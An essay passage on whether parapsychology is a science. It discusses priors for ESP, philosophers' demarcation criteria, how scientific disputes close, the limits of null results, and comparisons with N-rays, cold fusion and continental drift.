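Wagenmakers and colleagues used a prior of 10⁻²⁰ as an illustration and said that the exact number did not matter. Taken literally, a prior that low would be hard to defend, because it requires someone to be almost certain that they have understood what the laws of physics allow, and scientists have been wrong about such things. Jaynes recalls that educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as ignorant folklore, until meteorites fell at L'Aigle in France in 1803 and left fragments that scientists could examine.

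Jaynes put his prior probability for ESP at about one in ten billion. Following a suggestion by the statistician I. J. Good, he imagined that chance and real ESP were the only possibilities and asked how much success it would take to make them seem equally likely. One in ten billion corresponds to correctly naming about 14 of Rhine's symbols in a row. This method turns a vague feeling into a number, although two honest people can still arrive at very different numbers.

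Enough trials can overcome even a very low prior if the effect is real. If Bem's rate of 53.1 per cent were real, about 9,700 trials would on average bring a prior of 1 in 100 million up to even odds against chance, and a prior of 10⁻²⁰ would need about 24,300. Thouless was among the proponents who lost patience with the demand for ever stricter experiments. He called it vain to try to design an experiment that nobody could criticise, and wanted researchers to study how ESP works instead.

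The Transparent Psi Project ran 37,836 trials. If its participants had scored as Bem's did, even a reader who started by giving psi a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would have had to rule out luck. To keep rejecting psi, that reader would have had to argue that somebody had got past the project's safeguards or that its panel had missed a design flaw.

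## Whether parapsychology is a science

A reader who gives psi a probability of 10⁻²⁰ can still think the Transparent Psi Project was excellent science. Judging a claim improbable is different from judging its investigators unscientific, though critics of parapsychology have often done both. Philosophers call the problem of telling science from pseudoscience *demarcation*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), they agree much more about particular cases than about the criteria for deciding them. Nearly all of them accept that chemistry is a science and astrology is not. Parapsychology is a harder case because its researchers run controlled experiments on something that may not exist.

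### Popper's criterion

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a statement is scientific only if it could conflict with some conceivable observation. He called this property *falsifiability*, and in what seems to be his last account of it, he treated it as both necessary and sufficient for being scientific. He wrote that a theory is falsifiable if it contradicts a sentence describing an event that is logically possible to observe, even if nobody could observe it in practice.

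Parapsychology's experimental claims meet this standard about as well as psychology's do. Bem reported that students found the erotic picture in 53.1 per cent of trials, and a very long series of trials at 50 per cent would conflict with that rate. Strictly speaking, no series of trials can contradict a claim about probability, because the result could always be due to chance. The same is true of claims about drugs and inheritance, so researchers in all these fields decide how improbable a result must be before they reject a hypothesis.

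The bare claim that psi exists is not falsifiable, because someone somewhere could have the ability no matter how many experiments fail to find it. The claim that life exists on other planets is unfalsifiable for the same reason, yet few people call the astronomers who look for it unscientific.

Popper's criterion is also very easy to meet. The American philosopher Larry Laudan complained that it counts as scientific "every crank claim which makes ascertainably false assertions". Popper regarded astrology as a clear pseudoscience, but researchers have tested astrologers' predictions and refuted them. He also misjudged a real science when he wrote in 1976 that Darwinism was not a testable theory. He withdrew this claim the next year after biologists objected.

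Some of Popper's defenders therefore add that researchers must try hard to test a theory and must accept negative results. On this version, whether parapsychology is a science depends on what particular parapsychologists do. Rhine declined Price's committee on the ground that a failure would prove nothing, which counts against him. Schlitz and Delorme did better when they registered a prediction and then reported that it had failed.

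Popper privately believed in psi. Sommer, in *Psychical Research in the History and Philosophy of Science*, quotes a 1984 letter in which Popper told the historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness, "I feel confident that such things exist". Popper added that the attempt to make them scientific had so far been unsuccessful and had led to "a travesty". He asked Grattan-Guinness to keep this confidential, and it came out only after Popper's death.

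### Langmuir's symptoms

Irving Langmuir, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, was interested in how competent researchers deceive themselves. In a 1953 talk at a General Electric laboratory, he discussed ESP, flying saucers, and several discoveries that had turned out to be illusions, and he listed six symptoms of what he called "pathological science". Wheeler reprinted the list in The New York Review of Books as part of his case against the Parapsychological Association. He did not go through it point by point, so the table does.

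| Langmuir's symptom | Does parapsychology have it? |
|---|---|
| A barely detectable cause produces the effect, whose size hardly depends on the strength of the cause | Partly. Nobody can measure the cause, and proponents generally say that distance makes no difference |
| The effect stays close to the limit of detection, or takes very many measurements to find | Yes. Pooled analyses of the ganzfeld since the 1990s put the hit rate about two to seven points above chance |
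| Researchers claim great accuracy | No. They claim small and irregular effects |
| The theories are fantastic and contrary to experience | Partly. Precognition is contrary to experience, but the field has no accepted theory |
| Researchers meet criticism with excuses invented on the spot | Sometimes |
| The ratio of supporters to critics rises to about half and then falls to oblivion | No. Support among psychologists was a third at its highest, and the field still exists |

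Real effects can have several of these symptoms. For example, aspirin's benefit to the heart was hard to detect, and the behaviour of light in relativity theory is contrary to experience. The last symptom, the loss of support, cannot identify a field that is still active, because it can be seen only after it has happened. Langmuir's list describes well how self-deception has often looked, so a researcher whose work fits it should add controls, but the fit does not show that the researcher is mistaken. Langmuir was also describing bad episodes within science more than a kind of non-science.

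### Bunge's conditions

The philosopher and physicist Mario Bunge thought it was hopeless to look for a single criterion of science. He compared the problem to recognising fake gold, which requires checking several properties besides colour. In *What Is Pseudoscience?* (1984), he described any field of knowledge by ten components, including its research community, subject matter, mathematical tools, problems, accumulated knowledge, aims and methods. He also set out twelve conditions that a field must meet to be a science. For example, all ten components must change as a result of research, the subject matter must consist of real or "putatively" real things, and the field must overlap with at least one other research field. A field that fails any of the twelve is non-scientific, and if people advertise it as scientific, it is a pseudoscience.

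Bunge conceded that parapsychologists, unlike other pseudoscientists, did research. He had never heard of a psychoanalytic, chiropractic or homeopathic laboratory. But he thought parapsychology failed every criterion he checked. He said its researchers studied disembodied spirits, used statistics badly, ignored the brain, and kept retesting the same few conjectures. In his view, a century of work had produced no firm finding and no law. "Has anyone heard of the First Law of Clairvoyance?" he asked. He argued that an astronomer who saw an object that seemed to break the known laws would immediately suggest what it might be, such as a black hole, whereas parapsychologists were content to call their results unexplained.

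The complaint about findings and laws is the most damaging, and no experiment since 1984 has resolved it. Some of the other complaints are weak. The one about spirits applies to hardly any of the laboratory experiments. Optional stopping and selective reporting are real faults, but mainstream psychologists turned out to have them too. Bunge also called parapsychology a discipline without a subject matter because nobody had established that its objects exist, but his own condition requires only that they be putatively real. Physicists studied black holes for decades before anyone had established that they exist.

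Bunge offered another definition in the same article, a list of twelve marks, all of which a pseudoscience must have. One mark is that the field deals with many more practical problems, such as how to feel better or influence people, than problems of knowledge. Yet Bunge said that parapsychology had only one problem, to establish that paranormal phenomena exist, which is a problem of knowledge. So the field lacks one of the marks and is not a pseudoscience by this list, though it is one by his first definition. Bunge did not notice the conflict and concluded that parapsychology "passes muster as a pseudoscience".

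Some accepted sciences would also have trouble meeting Bunge's conditions. Superstring theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, has so far not been connected to new evidence. Bunge also requires a science to share the philosophical assumption that the world is made of concrete things that change according to laws. Sommer objects that requiring materialism would exclude many famous scientists, from Francis Bacon to Max Planck.

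Bunge accepted that a young field may look odd because it is new. He thought people should be cautious about such a field at first, but denounce it if it had not become a normal part of science after about half a century. Rhine's *Extra-Sensory Perception* had appeared exactly fifty years before Bunge wrote. Any fixed deadline is crude, but it is reasonable to expect more of an old field than of a new one.

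### Hansson's definition

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that a claim is pseudoscientific if it both conflicts with the most reliable knowledge currently available about its subject and belongs to a doctrine whose main proponents try to give the impression that it represents the most reliable knowledge on that subject.

Hansson explains the part about a doctrine with an imaginary biochemist. If she does one sloppy experiment after another on different topics, she is a bad scientist. If her sloppy experiments always lead her to conclude that a certain protein helps muscles contract, although no other scientist accepts this, people would call her work pseudoscience. People do not usually call fraud pseudoscience for the same reason. Most frauds want their results to agree with accepted theories, since a surprising result attracts attention.

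Some parapsychologists satisfy the clause about doctrine and others do not. Utts presented psychic functioning as reliable knowledge when she told the CIA that it was well established by the standards of any other science. The Parapsychological Association officially endorses no belief about psi, and Watt reported a hit rate from registered trials and a method for checking it. Most physicists and psychologists would judge that the claim that people can foresee pictures satisfies the other clause, because it conflicts with the most reliable knowledge available. The report that Watt's participants scored 94 hits in 300 sessions does not conflict with that knowledge.

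An accepted science can hardly fail this test as a whole, because accepted sciences supply most of the reliable knowledge used to judge claims. But an individual claim may fail it and still be true, as reports of meteorites once did. Hansson accepts that a claim's status can change as knowledge does, and that philosophers cannot settle it by reasoning alone, since only specialists in a subject know what its most reliable knowledge is.

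### Laudan's objection and two replies

In a 1983 paper on the demise of the demarcation problem, Laudan argued that the word "pseudoscience" adds nothing to specialists' judgement of whether a claim fits the evidence. He wanted a definition of science to give conditions that were individually necessary and jointly sufficient. Necessary conditions alone would identify only activities that are not sciences, and sufficient conditions alone would identify only activities that are. He found that the attempts from Aristotle to Popper had all failed, and he thought this was because the activities that people call scientific have too little in common. He called "pseudo-science" and "unscientific" hollow phrases that do "only emotive work", and wanted philosophers to ask how good the empirical and conceptual support for a claim is.

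The philosopher and biologist Pigliucci, in *The Demarcation Problem* (2013), replied that Laudan had demanded the wrong kind of definition. Ludwig Wittgenstein had pointed out that people use the word "game" without difficulty even though no single feature is common to all games. Many games have a winner, for example, but solitaire played for its own sake may not. Pigliucci thinks "science" works the same way, with overlapping features and borderline cases. He suggests starting with how much empirical support a field has and how coherent its theories are. Particle physics is high on both, the social sciences have plenty of evidence but incomplete theories, and astrology is low on both.

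Parapsychology's place on Pigliucci's scheme depends on who is judging the experiments. The philosopher Michael Scriven, who had criticised Price in 1956, wrote in 1964 that parapsychology had a factual basis but no theory, while psychoanalysis had a theory but no factual basis. On that view, parapsychology belongs near the social sciences. A critic who thinks the hits come from bias would put it near astrology. The scheme is useful because it allows for degrees, but applying it requires deciding how well the evidence supports psi, which is the question Laudan said we should have been asking.

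In a separate essay, IEET's *On parapsychology*, Pigliucci wrote that many philosophers consider it a hallmark of pseudoscience to keep making revolutionary claims when compelling evidence and theory persistently fail to appear. He thought this description fit parapsychology very well, but added that pseudoscientific status is a matter of history and can change.

The philosopher Boudry argues in *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error* (2013) that Laudan confused two problems: separating science from philosophy, history and everyday reasoning, which Boudry calls *territorial* demarcation and considers unimportant, and telling inquiry that deserves belief from an imitation, which he calls *normative* demarcation. Laudan rejected falsifiability as a criterion because the claim that the earth is six thousand years old would then count as science. He also rejected the requirement that scientists must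 have tested a claim well, because the well-supported claim that Bacon did not write Shakespeare's plays would then count too. The Shakespeare example is a problem only for territorial demarcation, since nobody needs protection from a well-supported historical claim.

Boudry thinks pseudoscience can be recognised by its defenders' habit of accepting favourable results at face value and explaining away unfavourable ones. He says parapsychology is notorious for this. His examples are the idea that sceptical onlookers disturb psychic phenomena and Kennedy's (2003) suggestion that psi may be actively evasive. Laudan had argued that this kind of behaviour is a fault in the people, not in their theory. Boudry answers that the two are often impossible to separate. When a parapsychologist blames a failed experiment on a sceptic in the room, nobody can say whether this is a personal lapse or an application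 of the field's own principles.

Boudry is right that looking only at the field's claims, and not at how people use them, would miss the problem. But his examples do not represent the whole field. Schmeidler and others turned some of the supposed escape clauses into predictions, and Kennedy himself considered how testable the explanations for evasive psi were. By Boudry's standard, a researcher who blames sceptics after an experiment fails behaves like a pseudoscientist, while those who agreed beforehand on the Transparent Psi Project's method and on what conclusions its results would support had given up their escape clauses. The standard is more useful for judging individual pieces of work than whole fields.

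### Alcock against Rao and Palmer

The December 1987 issue of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* carried two long articles on parapsychology. In one, *Parapsychology*, Alcock granted that the field looked like a science. It had research journals, annual conferences, grants, academic courses at about fifty American colleges, and a professional association in which more than half the members had doctorates. But he argued that none of this makes a field a science unless it has something to study, and that parapsychology has no subject matter until somebody demonstrates that paranormal phenomena exist.

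Defining psi by exclusion makes this worse, in his view, because a phenomenon leaves the field once it is explained. Some researchers once thought bats might use psi to find their way in the dark, but parapsychologists lost interest when biologists discovered that bats listen for echoes. Alcock also thought researchers meant more by "paranormal" than "unexplained", since science has always had anomalies and nobody calls most of them psychic. He concluded that their use of the word implied that the mind is partly independent of the physical world, and that parapsychologists were really looking for evidence of a soul. His other main criticism was that principles such as the experimenter effect let them explain away failures.

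In *The anomaly called psi*, Ramakrishna Rao and John Palmer, parapsychologists at the institute Rhine had founded, defined their subject so that it would exist whichever side was right. By "psi" they meant interactions between people and their surroundings that seem to exceed the known abilities of the senses and muscles, and that nobody has yet adequately explained in ordinary terms. They said parapsychology's job is to find the explanation, which might turn out to be ordinary. They added that surveys found most Americans believed they had had a psychic experience, and that such experiences deserve study whatever causes them.

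Rao and Palmer rejected the demand for a perfect experiment and argued that a suspicion of fraud that no precaution can remove is unfalsifiable. They proposed calling an experiment conclusive if a fault is highly unlikely to have produced the result. Their example was a series by Schmidt from the 1960s. The subject pressed one of four buttons to predict which of four lamps would light next, and radioactive decay then determined the lamp. A machine recorded both on paper tape, and long control runs showed no bias. Rao and Palmer concluded that sensory cues, machine bias, cheating by subjects and experimenter error could not reasonably explain Schmidt's high scores. That left dishonesty by the experimenter, and Levy's case, a few years after Schmidt's series, had shown that automatic recording does not exclude it.

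Rao and Palmer had the stronger argument about subject matter. People can investigate scientifically whether something exists, and if Alcock's condition were a general rule, nobody could begin such an investigation. Physicists studied gravitational waves long before they detected any. Alcock could fairly answer that a field should not have this allowance indefinitely, and that physicists had a theory predicting how strong the waves would be.

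However, Rao and Palmer's modest definition makes the existence of psi a much weaker claim than most readers would assume. If a receiver keeps scoring hits because of an unnoticed clue, that is psi by their definition until somebody finds the clue. They did not always keep to this meaning, since they suggest in the same article that psi may be a single coherent process with practical applications, which nobody would say of a collection of unexplained scores. Boudry describes a similar move among pseudoscientists, who make a bold claim and retreat to a weaker version when criticized. Alcock praised Palmer for the cautious definition but complained that most parapsychologists wrote about psi as a cause.

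The charge that the field is really a search for the soul fits some researchers but not others. Richet became convinced of telepathy and clairvoyance, but he was a materialist who rejected spirits and expected a physical explanation. Motives are also a poor test of whether work is scientific, since Kepler's astronomy was closely connected to his astrology, and Newton cared deeply about biblical prophecy.

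### A critic changes his mind

Chris French, a Goldsmiths psychologist who helped repeat Bem's memory experiment and found no effect, taught for years that parapsychology was a pseudoscience. In 2021, *Why I now believe parapsychology is a science not a pseudoscience* explained why he had changed his mind. He still does not believe in psi, and after nearly 150 years of research he does not expect to.

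French compares the boundary of science to dusk. There is no exact moment when day becomes night, but nobody confuses noon with midnight. He uses benchmarks rather than strict criteria. These include testable hypotheses, reproducible findings, agreed procedures, proper controls and links with other sciences, and a field can meet each of them fully, partly or not at all. Getting to know parapsychologists had already persuaded him that they were not all incompetent. He thought it unfair to judge the field only by its worst work, and feared that psychology would also do badly if judged that way.

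A 2003 study by Marie-Catherine Mousseau finally changed his mind. She examined articles in three mainstream journals, including the *British Journal of Psychology* and a physics journal, and four "fringe" journals, including the *Journal of Parapsychology* and the *Journal of Scientific Exploration*. She checked them against common descriptions of pseudoscience.

| Supposed mark of pseudoscience | What Mousseau found |
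|---|---|
| Looks only for confirmation | Almost half of the fringe articles reported that a hypothesis had failed, against none of the mainstream ones |
| Relies on anecdotes | 43% of fringe articles were empirical, and almost a quarter reported laboratory experiments |
| Never changes its beliefs | 17% of fringe articles dealt with theory and proposed new hypotheses |
| Does not correct itself | 29% of fringe articles discussed progress, problems or questions of method, against none of the mainstream ones |
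| Ignores other sciences | More than a third of fringe citations were to mainstream science journals, while 90% of mainstream citations (99% in physics) stayed within the same field |

These figures are good evidence against the view that parapsychologists are believers who never report a failure, but weaker evidence that the field is healthy. Seven journals is a small sample, and the *Journal of Scientific Exploration* covers other unorthodox subjects besides parapsychology. If psi does not exist, we would expect many hypotheses about it to fail, and the absence of any failures in the mainstream journals suggests a fault in those journals. Frequent discussion of method may mean that a field corrects itself, or that it has never settled its basic questions. Mousseau's figures, as French gives them, show that parapsychologists cite physics and psychology, but not that physicists and psychologists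 use parapsychologists' findings.

French has another argument that does not depend on Mousseau. He, Wiseman, Blackmore and other critics have spent years testing paranormal claims, and he says that when they do so, they are doing parapsychology and working scientifically. It would be odd if the same experiment were science when a sceptic ran it and pseudoscience when a believer did. Alcock took a similar view of the people involved. He wrote in his introduction to a collection of articles by proponents and critics that all of them were committed to the scientific method.

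### How the two sides argued

The sociologists Collins and Pinch (1979), in *The construction of the paranormal*, looked at what scientists did in the dispute instead of measuring them against a criterion. They distinguished two settings. In the *constitutive* setting, scientists do experiments, develop theories and publish in journals, and this work is supposed to decide which claims become knowledge. The *contingent* setting includes popular articles, gossip, fund-raising, recruitment and competition for posts, which are not supposed to affect that decision.

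Collins and Pinch found that both sides relied heavily on tactics that no textbook of scientific method recommends. Critics simply refused to believe the results, associated the field with occult beliefs, attacked researchers personally, and treated the possibility of fraud as a sufficient answer. Parapsychologists tried to win acceptance by acquiring the outward signs of a science, such as university posts, elaborate equipment and affiliation with the AAAS. The paper's subtitle, "Nothing unscientific is happening", refers to Collins and Pinch's view that scientists also use such tactics in ordinary disputes, though usually less visibly.

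Their account helps explain how parapsychology's standing could change when the evidence had not. Both sides used tactics, but their arguments were not all equally good. Unlike Rogosin's remark about McDougall, Britt's 1938 demonstration with the ESP cards was a reason to doubt Rhine's scores.

Collins was not neutral about every tactic. In a 2002 article quoted by Sommer, he and Robert Evans objected to prominent scientists' support for the magician James Randi, who was famous for exposing psychics. They called this support "a dereliction of scientific duty" because they thought scientists should contribute their own best research and not leave the job to outside groups.

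Sommer makes a similar complaint about philosophers. He argues that those who dismissed psychical research, from Rogosin in 1938 to Pigliucci and Boudry in 2013, relied on popular books and sceptical magazines and rarely on the experimental reports. He says they also tended to count failed replications in mainstream journals and ignore successful ones in parapsychology journals. He thinks the people with the strongest misgivings usually made the least effort to read the sources.

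Bunge's article partly supports Sommer's charge. It appeared in *The Skeptical Inquirer*, the magazine of the committee that campaigned against the paranormal. Bunge sent readers to books by Hansel, Alcock and Randi for details of the field's failings, and to the magazine's back issues for examples of deception. Boudry's few examples also rely partly on sceptical books. But the charge does not apply to the critics who knew the experiments best, such as Hyman, who analysed every ganzfeld study he could find. A philosopher who has read only Hansel may have a distorted idea of Rhine's laboratory, but Hansel himself had visited it.

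### Method, findings and standing

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating a field's methods, its findings, and its standing among other fields, any of which "science" can refer to. French and the AAAS Council were judging methods. Alcock and Bunge gave most weight to findings. Jastrow and Münsterberg were defending the standing of psychology.

In most sciences, standing, sound methods and lasting findings go together, so nobody has to choose among them. Parapsychology has repeatedly had some without the others. Soal had high standing and a famous finding, but he had falsified his records. Bem's paper appeared in a leading journal, but replications failed to reproduce its finding. The Transparent Psi Project used stricter methods than most of psychology and found no psi effect.

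The best parapsychology uses methods that are scientific by any standard ordinary psychology could meet, though the worst does not. The field has no findings that independent laboratories can reliably reproduce, and by Bunge's standard or Pigliucci's that is enough to exclude it from science, however well its researchers work. Its scientific standing has not closely followed either its methods or its findings. The AAAS admitted the field in 1969 without agreeing that it had found anything, and most scientists had stopped looking at its results long before its researchers began registering their experiments.

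## How a question closes without being refuted

Most scientists stopped treating psi as an open question without anyone having refuted it. *Closure* is the process by which a scientific community stops treating a question as open. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp (1987) used the word only for the outcome of that process in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, a chapter in *Scientific Controversies*, edited by H. Tristram Engelhardt and Arthur Caplan. He complained that the word blurs the important distinction between a dispute that somebody resolved and one that ended with the truth still unknown.

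### Five ways for a dispute to end

Each of Beauchamp's five kinds of closure, summarised in Vallverdú's *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (2005), has a rough match in the history of parapsychology.

| Kind of closure | How the dispute ends | Nearest case in parapsychology |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | Evidence or reasoning settles the matter | Markwick's discovery of the extra digits in Soal's records |
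| Consensus | People agree that the results are good enough, without a decisive argument | Psychologists' rejection of mediums after the Palladino sittings |
| Procedure | People follow rules designed to end the dispute | The 1995 evaluation, after which the CIA declined to take over remote viewing |
| Natural death | Researchers lose interest and move on | Card guessing |
| Negotiation | The parties agree on terms that suit them | Hyman and Honorton's 1986 agreement that selective reporting could not explain the ganzfeld results |

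Only one question in the table was settled by argument, and it concerned one man's honesty. Card guessing, once the main evidence for ESP, simply went out of use. Nobody has ever shown how Pearce got his scores, but parapsychologists moved on to designs they thought more promising, and critics had no new card scores to dispute.

The sociologist Allan Mazur held that a public controversy closes once officials choose a policy, whether or not scientists have settled the question. The CIA's decision fits this idea, since Utts and Hyman still disagreed about the laboratory results when the programme shut down.

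Vallverdú adds another kind, *mimetic* closure, in which people accept someone else's verdict without checking it. Unlike the other five, it describes the average chemist or biologist, who has never read a ganzfeld report. His example is the artificial sweetener cyclamate. When the United States banned it in 1969, Sweden and Finland prepared within three days to do the same, without running their own tests. Scientists have to rely on each other like this most of the time, and it works if somebody competent has done the checking. In parapsychology, a few competent people had checked the evidence, above all Hyman, but many others took their opinion from Hansel's book or from a magazine.

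A dispute can also end because people decide to ask a different question. Many people report experiences that seem like telepathy, and anomalistic psychologists such as French study how hallucination, false memory and misjudged coincidence could produce such reports. That research can go on whether or not psi exists, and psychologists readily accept it.

A dispute in medicine ended similarly. The chemist Linus Pauling claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could help cancer patients, but two trials at the Mayo Clinic, in 1979 and 1985, found no benefit. The sociologists Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards set out two accounts of what followed. In the first, the trials refuted Pauling, and only his persistence needs explaining. In the second, the researchers tested the vitamin by their own ideas of how a cancer drug should work, and the medical profession then closed the question by denying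 him a platform and blocking further trials. Proponents of psi could give the second account of much of their own history, but not easily of the Transparent Psi Project, because Bem and other proponents helped design it.

### What a null result can exclude

Even a very large experiment that finds no effect cannot rule out a very small one. In the last of the three online studies by Walleczek and colleagues, participants found the erotic picture in 50.07 per cent of 217,800 trials, with a standard error of 0.11 points. The true rate therefore probably lies between about 49.9 and 50.3 per cent. Bem's 53.1 per cent is about 28 standard errors above the study's result. The study also excludes 51 per cent, the rate Kekecs and colleagues designed their experiment to detect. It does not exclude 50.1 per cent, and if that were the true rate, a study of this size would reach significance only about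 a quarter of the time.

The number of trials a test needs follows from a short calculation. In a test that counts only high scores, a result must be at least 1.645 standard deviations above chance to be significant at the 0.05 level. For an 80 per cent probability of reaching that threshold, the expected result must be another 0.84 standard deviations higher, or about 2.49 above chance. The standard deviation of a hit rate near one half is 0.5 ÷ √n, where n is the number of trials. If d is the departure from 50 per cent, the test therefore needs (2.49 × 0.5 ÷ d)² trials.

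| True hit rate | Trials needed | Participants, at 18 erotic trials each |
|---|---|---|
| 53.1% | about 1,600 | about 90 |
| 51% | about 15,500 | about 860 |
| 50.1% | about 1.5 million | about 86,000 |
| 50.01% | about 155 million | about 8.6 million |

Detecting a supposed effect one-tenth the size takes an experiment a hundred times larger. Pooling all 420,472 of the project's erotic trials lowers the upper limit on the hit rate to about 50.04 per cent, partly because scores in the first two studies were unexplainedly low. A proponent could then suggest a rate of 50.03 per cent, which would take about 17 million trials to test.

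If the true hit rate were 50.1 per cent, an experiment with Bem's 1,560 trials would have had about a 6 per cent chance of a significant result, compared with 5 per cent if there were no effect. Bem's experiment is therefore practically no evidence for an effect that small, and someone who falls back on 50.1 per cent needs a new reason to believe in it. Proponents would do better to name in advance the smallest effect they would defend, so that a null result can exclude it.

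French thinks the debate is lopsided. In *Will the debate about 'psi' ever be settled?* (Roe, French and Taylor, 2024), an exchange in the British Psychological Society's magazine, he argued that it could be settled if psi exists, but would otherwise probably "rumble on forever". Parapsychologists could settle it with an effect that other laboratories can reliably reproduce, or with one gifted person who can perform under proper controls. Sceptics have no equivalent way to settle it, because nobody can show that the decisive experiment will never arrive.

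That is true of proof, but scientists seldom wait for proof before they drop a subject. It also applies less to particular claims than to psi in general. French points out that Bem's own meta-analysis included 27 experiments, with 4,601 participants in total, on whether people remember words better if they practice them after the memory test. Together, the experiments gave no significant result.

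Chris Roe, the Northampton parapsychologist who took the other side, replied that sceptics should offer testable explanations instead of vague suspicions of error. He also had doubts about the Transparent Psi Project, because about 60 per cent of its trials came from group sessions and the researchers who ran it had a median score of 1.5 out of 23 on a scale of belief in psi. Roe worried that these researchers might have affected the participants in ordinary psychological ways. But in the online studies no experimenter met the participants, and Bem's effect did not appear there either. Roe could still say that psi needs a friendly experimenter in the room, which could be tested.

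### Believing a claim and pursuing it

French does not believe in psi, but he told Roe that the best evidence is strong enough to justify more research. His position is consistent, because scientists can reasonably *pursue* a theory, meaning work on it, when they do not yet *accept* it, meaning treat it as true or at least as the best one available. In *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, Fischer traces this distinction to a 1977 book by Laudan, the philosopher who later wanted to drop the word "pseudoscience".

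Most of the psychologists surveyed in 1938 called ESP research legitimate without believing in ESP. They could do so without funding it, whereas a funder has to take the money from something else. Four considerations bear on whether to fund such research.

*Rationally warranted promise*, a paper on how to judge which ideas deserve work, treats the choice as a matter of using resources efficiently for possible gains in knowledge. Its main example is the choice of future particle colliders, which cost billions. Psi experiments are much cheaper. Walleczek's participants received vouchers worth about €1 to €2 each, so vouchers for the 86,000 people needed to test for 50.1 per cent would cost perhaps €90,000 to €170,000. If psi were real, the discovery would be enormous. However, the same reasoning would support any cheap search for something astonishing, so it can't justify psi research by itself.

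Laudan thought it rational to pursue a line of research that was solving problems faster than its rivals, even if its total record was still poor. This protects new ideas, and *What Should We Do in Science?* similarly argues that nobody can judge a new programme by successes it has not had time to achieve. Parapsychology has had time, but French says it still has no effect robust enough for a psychology laboratory class. Roe answers that he can't think of any effect in psychology that reliable either, and that the average effects in psi experiments, mostly 0.1 to 0.2, are about as large as those psychologists find when they repeat or preregister their own studies. He is right about the averages, but the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour, works in nearly every class that tries it.

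A theory of psi would tell researchers where to look and how large an effect to expect. Without one, each new experiment is mostly another search for a departure from chance. Walleczek and colleagues write that parapsychologists have reported thousands of anomalous results over a hundred years, and that nobody has yet traced any of them to a psi factor in the participant. They suggest calling all these results "unidentified laboratory phenomena", the name they gave their own low score.

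The best case for parapsychology is its useful by-products. Its researchers adopted randomisation, registered reports and meta-analysis early, and Roe says double-blind designs are still much more common there than in other social sciences. Walleczek's team ran its studies partly to show how other fields could check their procedures for hidden bias. These benefits justify some psi experiments even for people who are sure psi does not exist, but not an unlimited number, since research on effects known to be real can also improve methods.

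### N-rays, cold fusion and continental drift

Scientists have rejected ideas that turned out to be right, as proponents sometimes point out, but they have also rejected many that were wrong. It helps to compare how the two kinds of case went.

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. He detected it by eye, as a slight brightening of a faint light in a dark room, and dozens of other scientists, most of them French, reported seeing it too. The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in 1904. In the dark he secretly removed the prism that was supposed to spread the rays out, and Blondlot went on reading the same positions. Scientists outside France lost interest almost at once. Blondlot never conceded, and he declined a test that required him to say which of two sealed boxes contained a source of the rays.

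This was closure by argument, and it was quick because Wood could remove the supposed cause and check whether the effect remained. Psi can't be tested this way because, as Alcock complained, nobody knows how to remove it.

In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar of heavy water at room temperature. Their evidence was unexplained heat. Known fusion reactions producing that much heat would also have released enough neutrons to kill people in the room. Other laboratories found neither the heat nor the neutrons. Within the year a US Department of Energy panel judged the evidence unpersuasive and advised against a special programme, but was willing to let modest experiments continue.

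Most physicists regarded the matter as closed, but a small group of believers carried on, blaming the failures on the wrong metal or too little hydrogen inside it. From 2015 Google paid about thirty researchers to look again. In 2019 they reported that they had found no evidence of cold fusion, though they had built better instruments for measuring heat. They could not reliably pack as much hydrogen into the metal as proponents thought necessary, so their results did not rule out every version of the claim. Cold fusion is probably the closest parallel to parapsychology, because the null result leaves a loophole and a few sceptical people think another look is worth the money.

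Continental drift is a contrasting case. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined, and pointed to matching coastlines, fossils and rocks on the two sides of the Atlantic. By the end of the 1920s most geologists had rejected the idea, especially in the United States. They correctly objected that the forces he suggested were far too weak to move a continent.

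New evidence, not Wegener's, reopened the question of continental drift. In the 1950s physicists studying the magnetism of ancient rocks found that rocks in Europe and North America recorded different past positions for the magnetic pole. The positions agreed if the two continents had once been joined, with no Atlantic between them. In the early 1960s geologists suggested that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews reasoned that, because the Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, the spreading sea floor should carry magnetic stripes that match on the two sides of a ridge. Ship surveys published in 1966 showed almost perfectly symmetrical stripes, and most geologists changed their minds within a few years.

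Geologists still did not fully understand what drove the movement, so the missing mechanism had not ruled out drift. Drift's standing changed because researchers with other interests had produced a new kind of measurement, and it matched a prediction that could easily have failed. The few geologists who had kept working on drift also helped, which is a good argument for letting people pursue unpopular ideas. Parapsychologists have changed their equipment several times, but their main evidence is still an excess of hits.

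### Where the matter stands

Brain recordings could give researchers evidence other than guesses, if people responded to hidden targets in a consistent way that differed from their response to blanks. In 2026 a team led by the neuroscientist David Acunzo published a review in *NeuroImage* that covered more than seventy years of this research and rated the quality of 129 studies. The University of Virginia School of Medicine's *Scientists Mine 70 Years of Research in Search of Answers About ESP* (2026) reports that many of the studies had small samples, inconsistent analyses or inadequate controls, and that other researchers often failed to repeat the results. The team called it "premature" to draw conclusions about brain activity related to psi, but saw some promise in studies of alpha waves, a common brain rhythm, while people tried to guess the figure on a hidden card.

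The reviewers work in a university unit that has studied such claims since 1967, so they are unlikely to be hostile to them. They recommended larger samples, shared definitions and more repetition, much as Hyman and Honorton had forty years earlier. Acunzo and others had also retested Bill Delmore, who had scored highly in the 1970s. He tried to locate a hidden dot inside an ellipse while a second person in a distant room looked at either its position or a blank screen. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *David Acunzo*, Delmore's overall score was not significant. He came closest to significance (p = 0.078) when the researcher who had tested him in the 1970s was looking at the target.

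Alcock thinks science was right to abandon the search. He finds the evidence no better than it was in the nineteenth century, and adds that physicists who make extremely delicate measurements never encounter paranormal anomalies. That is a good argument against psychokinesis, but it has less bearing on ESP, which physics experiments do not usually test. He also notes that alchemy and phrenology died out while parapsychology has continued, which he attributes to its researchers' belief that the mind is more than the brain.

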